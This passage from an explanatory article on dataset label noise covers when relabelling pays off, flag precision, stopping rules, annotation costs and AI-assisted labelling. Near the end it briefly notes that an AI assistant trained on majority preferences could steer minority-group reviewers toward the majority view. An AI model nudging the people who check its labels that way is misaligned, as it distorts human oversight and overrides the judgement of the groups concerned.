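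Later work with newer models relies more on machine labels. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) used 500 human preference labels to train a simple classifier on a model's internal activity, which then labelled up to 50,000 more pairs. In tests on versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, training on these machine labels worked better than training directly on the 500 human ones.

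The number of labels may explain this, even though the classifier matched the human label only 57–62% of the time on Anthropic's HH dataset. If we treat the human labels as correct and the classifier's errors as random, a label with 60% accuracy is worth (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 4%, of a correct one. Fifty thousand of them would be worth about 2,000 human labels, four times the original 500.

Cheap labels are worth less than this when their errors are systematic. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (2026) compared 1,497 human labels with the same number from a language model. Classifiers trained on the human labels scored 2.9 to 3.3 points higher in F1. Training on all 11,451 machine labels, 7.6 times as many, narrowed the gap to between 1.1 and 2.3 points.

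### The same budget in a larger dataset

Suppose a dataset has *N* labels, of which a share ν is wrong, and the owner pays for *B* reviews with flag precision *p* and oracle error rate ε. By the break-even calculation, the reviews remove *B*(*p* − ε) errors, so the remaining error rate is

ν − (*B*/*N*)(*p* − ε).

In the running example, 8% of the labels are wrong, half of the flagged labels are wrong, and the reviewer errs 10% of the time. The table shows the effect of 1,000 reviews on datasets of different sizes. The last two columns again count each label as (1 − 2η)² clean labels.

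| Labels in the dataset | Error rate after 1,000 reviews | Clean labels gained | Gain relative to the dataset's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4% | 1,410 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 7.6% | 1,350 | 1.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 7.96% | 1,340 | 0.19% |

The reviews add almost the same amount of information in each case, but a model that already has the equivalent of 700,000 clean labels will hardly benefit from 1,340 more.

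A larger dataset offers more obvious errors to choose from, so flag precision may be higher for the first 1,000 suspects in a million labels. But even if all 1,000 were wrong and the reviewer corrected every one, the error rate would fall only to 7.9%. Halving the initial rate would take 100,000 reviews at the original precision.

A correction reaches further when it applies to many labels. If the reviewer notices that workers mark every comment containing a harmless dialect word as offensive, the owner can search for the word and recheck all of those comments, or change the instructions for future work.

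### When to stop

Flag precision has to fall as the review goes on. If 800 of the forum's 10,000 labels are wrong and the first 2,000 suspects include 650 of them, only 150 of the other 8,000 comments are mislabeled, which is less than 2%. The table continues the example with invented numbers and a reviewer who still errs 10% of the time.

| Batch of 1,000 | Wrong labels in the batch | Labels the reviewer changes | Errors left in the dataset |
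|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 500 | 500 | 400 |
| 2nd | 150 | 220 | 350 |
| 3rd | 60 | 148 | 390 |
| 4th | 30 | 124 | 460 |
| 5th to 10th, together | 60 | 648 | 1,000 |

If the reviewer relabels everything, the final error rate is the reviewer's own, ε. Here that is 10%, worse than the 8% at the start. The owner should stop after the second batch, before precision falls below the break-even point of *p* = ε.

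The owner cannot see *p* directly and might take the number of changed labels as a sign of progress. But a reviewer also changes right labels to wrong ones. With two classes, the share of labels the reviewer changes is

*c* = *p*(1 − ε) + (1 − *p*)ε.

At the break-even point, the reviewer changes 2ε(1 − ε) of the labels, or 18% in the example, without making the dataset any cleaner. If the owner has estimated ε from hidden gold labels, they can calculate *p* as (*c* − ε)/(1 − 2ε). For the second batch, this is (0.22 − 0.10)/0.80, or 15%.

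If the owner can also buy labels for new comments, it makes sense to stop earlier. With an error rate of η, the dataset is worth *N*(1 − 2η)² clean labels. Removing one error adds about 4(1 − 2η) to this, and a review removes *p* − ε errors on average. A new label with the usual chance of error adds (1 − 2η)². At equal prices, a review is therefore the better purchase only if

*p* − ε > (1 − 2η)/4.

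With 8% of labels wrong, precision has to exceed the reviewer's error rate by 21 points. The first batch meets this requirement with a difference of 40 points, but the second falls short with a difference of only 5. With 30% of labels wrong, the required difference drops to 10 points, which is consistent with the larger gains from relabelling noisy data. The rule assumes random errors and two classes, so it is only a rough guide.

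The rule also helps explain the small gains in *Clean or Annotate*. Suppose workers err 20% of the time on a two-class task and 57% of the flagged labels are wrong. Two extra votes correct a wrong label if both are right (64% of the time) and spoil a right label if both are wrong (4%). For 1,000 flagged examples, this removes about 350 errors with 2,000 votes, or 17 errors per 100 votes. The rule requires 15, so relabelling would be only slightly better than buying new labels.

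The most direct way to decide is to measure how the model improves as labels are added. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, did this with webcam images of Mount Fuji, which volunteers paid by the hour sorted by how clearly the mountain was visible. They trained the same model on growing shares of the labels, five times each:

| Training and validation labels | Accuracy |
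|---|---|
| 703 | 61.2% |
| 1,405 | 65.0% |
| 3,513 | 68.2% |
| 7,025 | 70.2% |
| 14,049 | 71.0% |

Training on a quarter of the labels gave 96% of the accuracy reached with all of them. Going from half the labels to all of them took about half of the campaign's 55 hours of labelling and added 0.8 points. A dataset owner can train on 25%, 50% and 100% of the existing labels to see whether more are likely to be worth collecting. Measuring how accuracy changes with the amount of correction would require several rounds of review and a clean test set.

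### Cleaner labels and better models

Halving the label error rate reduces the model's errors by less than half. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, replacing every label with the gold label raised accuracy on offensive language from 81.5% to 82.0%. Apparently, most of the wrong labels had done little harm, and most of the remaining mistakes came from the difficulty of the task.

The result also depends on which errors are corrected. Early in Al Forhad and Shi's test on photographs of clothing, targeted relabelling had reportedly corrected 14% of the wrong labels and random relabelling 16%. Yet the classifier's accuracy was 62% after targeted relabelling and 58% after random relabelling. If those doubtful correction rates are right, targeted relabelling probably corrected labels that had more influence on the model. And if the remaining errors are systematic, a model can still learn the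 same wrong rule from a dataset with a lower error rate.

Sometimes the categories are too fine for correction to work. Volunteers in the Mount Fuji project chose among four levels of visibility, and they matched the reference annotator's exact level only 49% of the time. When that annotator relabelled 232 of their own images about three months later, 54% of the labels changed. Some of these changes probably happened because the options had changed, since 71 of the images lacked a visibility level in at least one of the two rounds. If all 71 count as changed, about a third of the other 161 labels also changed.

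Having this annotator correct the volunteers' labels would mostly replace one unstable judgement with another. But 89% of the 161 images stayed in the same half of the scale, good or poor, and the volunteers agreed with the reference on good versus poor 90% of the time. If a traveller only needs to know whether the mountain is worth the trip, merging the four levels into two removes most of the disagreement at no cost.

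### What a large project costs

Annotation times vary so much that the type of task largely determines the price. The Mount Fuji project collected 23,894 labels in about 55 hours of active work, or one every 8.3 seconds. The median decision took 3 to 4 seconds in most sessions, so a budget based on that median would cover less than half of the time needed.

The table applies measured times to a dataset of one million items. With the precision and reviewer from the running example, 100,000 reviews would reduce the error rate from 8% to 4%. The second row uses the time crowdworkers took without suggestions in Schroeder and colleagues' study, and the third uses onPanda's mean time for token correction.

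| Task | Time per item | 100,000 items | 100,000 items, three people each | All million items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a webcam image | 8.3 s | 230 hours | 690 hours | 2,300 hours |
| Label the themes in a conversation | 54 s | 1,500 hours | 4,500 hours | 15,000 hours |
| Correct a model's description of an image | 516 s | 14,300 hours | 43,000 hours | 143,000 hours |

At $20 an hour, the hours in the first column would cost about $4,600, $30,000 and $287,000. Training the annotators, settling disagreements and retraining the model would cost extra.

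Cheaper workers can make so many mistakes that the savings aren't worth it. Totakura and colleagues paid four cents per text and expected 3,000 texts to take 20 to 25 hours, which is $4.80 to $6.00 an hour. At four cents each, 100,000 reviews would cost only $4,000. But their workers got about 44% of the film plots wrong. With *p* = 50% and ε = 44%, the reviews would only reduce an error rate of 8% to 7.4%.

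### AI assistance for the corrector

An AI model can make correction take less work by pointing out possible mistakes. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to critique code written by ChatGPT for the people reviewing it. But an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues showed that suggested labels do not necessarily save time.

The larger saving comes from having a model label everything first and people check only part of it. In the study of cybersecurity tweets, the charges for choosing a model and labelling 11,451 tweets came to less than $0.70. At that rate, labelling a million short texts would cost about $60, compared with $40,000 for human labels at four cents each, so almost the whole budget would go to human checking.

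*DECODE* (2026) measured what human labels add to a difficult task, sorting 16,384 features of a neural network into five diagnostic categories. Three experts labelled some features by hand, and an automatic method spread each expert's labels to the rest. On 233 features with a reference label, the experts' own labels had F1 scores of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the automatic labels.

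Pooling the experts' work replaced about 420 automatic labels with human ones across the three experts' sets. This changed 259 labels, for a net gain of 158 correct ones, or about 38 per 100 replacements, well above the break-even point. The replacements may also have made up to 50 correct labels wrong. A further majority vote, on the features with two or three human labels, changed 21 labels for a net gain of only nine.

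These figures depend on reference labels that were not fully independent of AI. A language model wrote a rationale for each label, and the person who decided the final labels consulted those rationales. If a rationale was persuasive but wrong, the reference labels could contain the same mistake.

Human checking also changes which errors are left. Suppose a model gets 10% of labels wrong, half through obvious slips and half through plausible misunderstandings of a rule. If reviewers catch 82% of the slips and 31% of the misunderstandings, as Beck and colleagues' participants did with similar errors, 0.9% of the labels will still contain slips and about 3.5% misunderstandings. The total falls by more than half, but almost four fifths of the remaining errors are now misunderstandings that the reviewers accepted as correct.

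Using several models in place of people does not remove the problem. Totakura and colleagues replaced their crowdworkers with ten machine-learning models, all trained on the same 500 starting labels. The models' individual accuracies ranged from 56% to 83%, overlapping with those of the human workers, but most of the active learning methods stopped improving the classifier or made it worse when they used the models' labels. Models trained on the same data probably repeat each other's mistakes and add little information beyond what was in that data.

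AI labels are also a poor substitute when the owner wants the judgement of a particular group. Galatolo and Beloucif asked a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model to choose between chatbot answers. It matched the recorded preference in 90% of pairs from one dataset but only 47% from the HH dataset, slightly worse than guessing. People agree on about 63% of HH pairs. A third dataset contains preferences from people in many countries. Before a model was trained to follow common preferences, its internal activity differed between the preferred and rejected answers in this dataset, but afterwards the difference was much weaker or absent. An AI assistant trained this way could steer reviewers from a minority group towards the majority's view.

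To detect errors that the reviewers share with the model, the owner needs some labels from people who have not seen the model's answer. At 54 seconds each, 400 such labels take six hours. If these people know the rules and belong to the groups concerned, the owner can estimate the number of shared errors by comparing their labels with the assisted ones.
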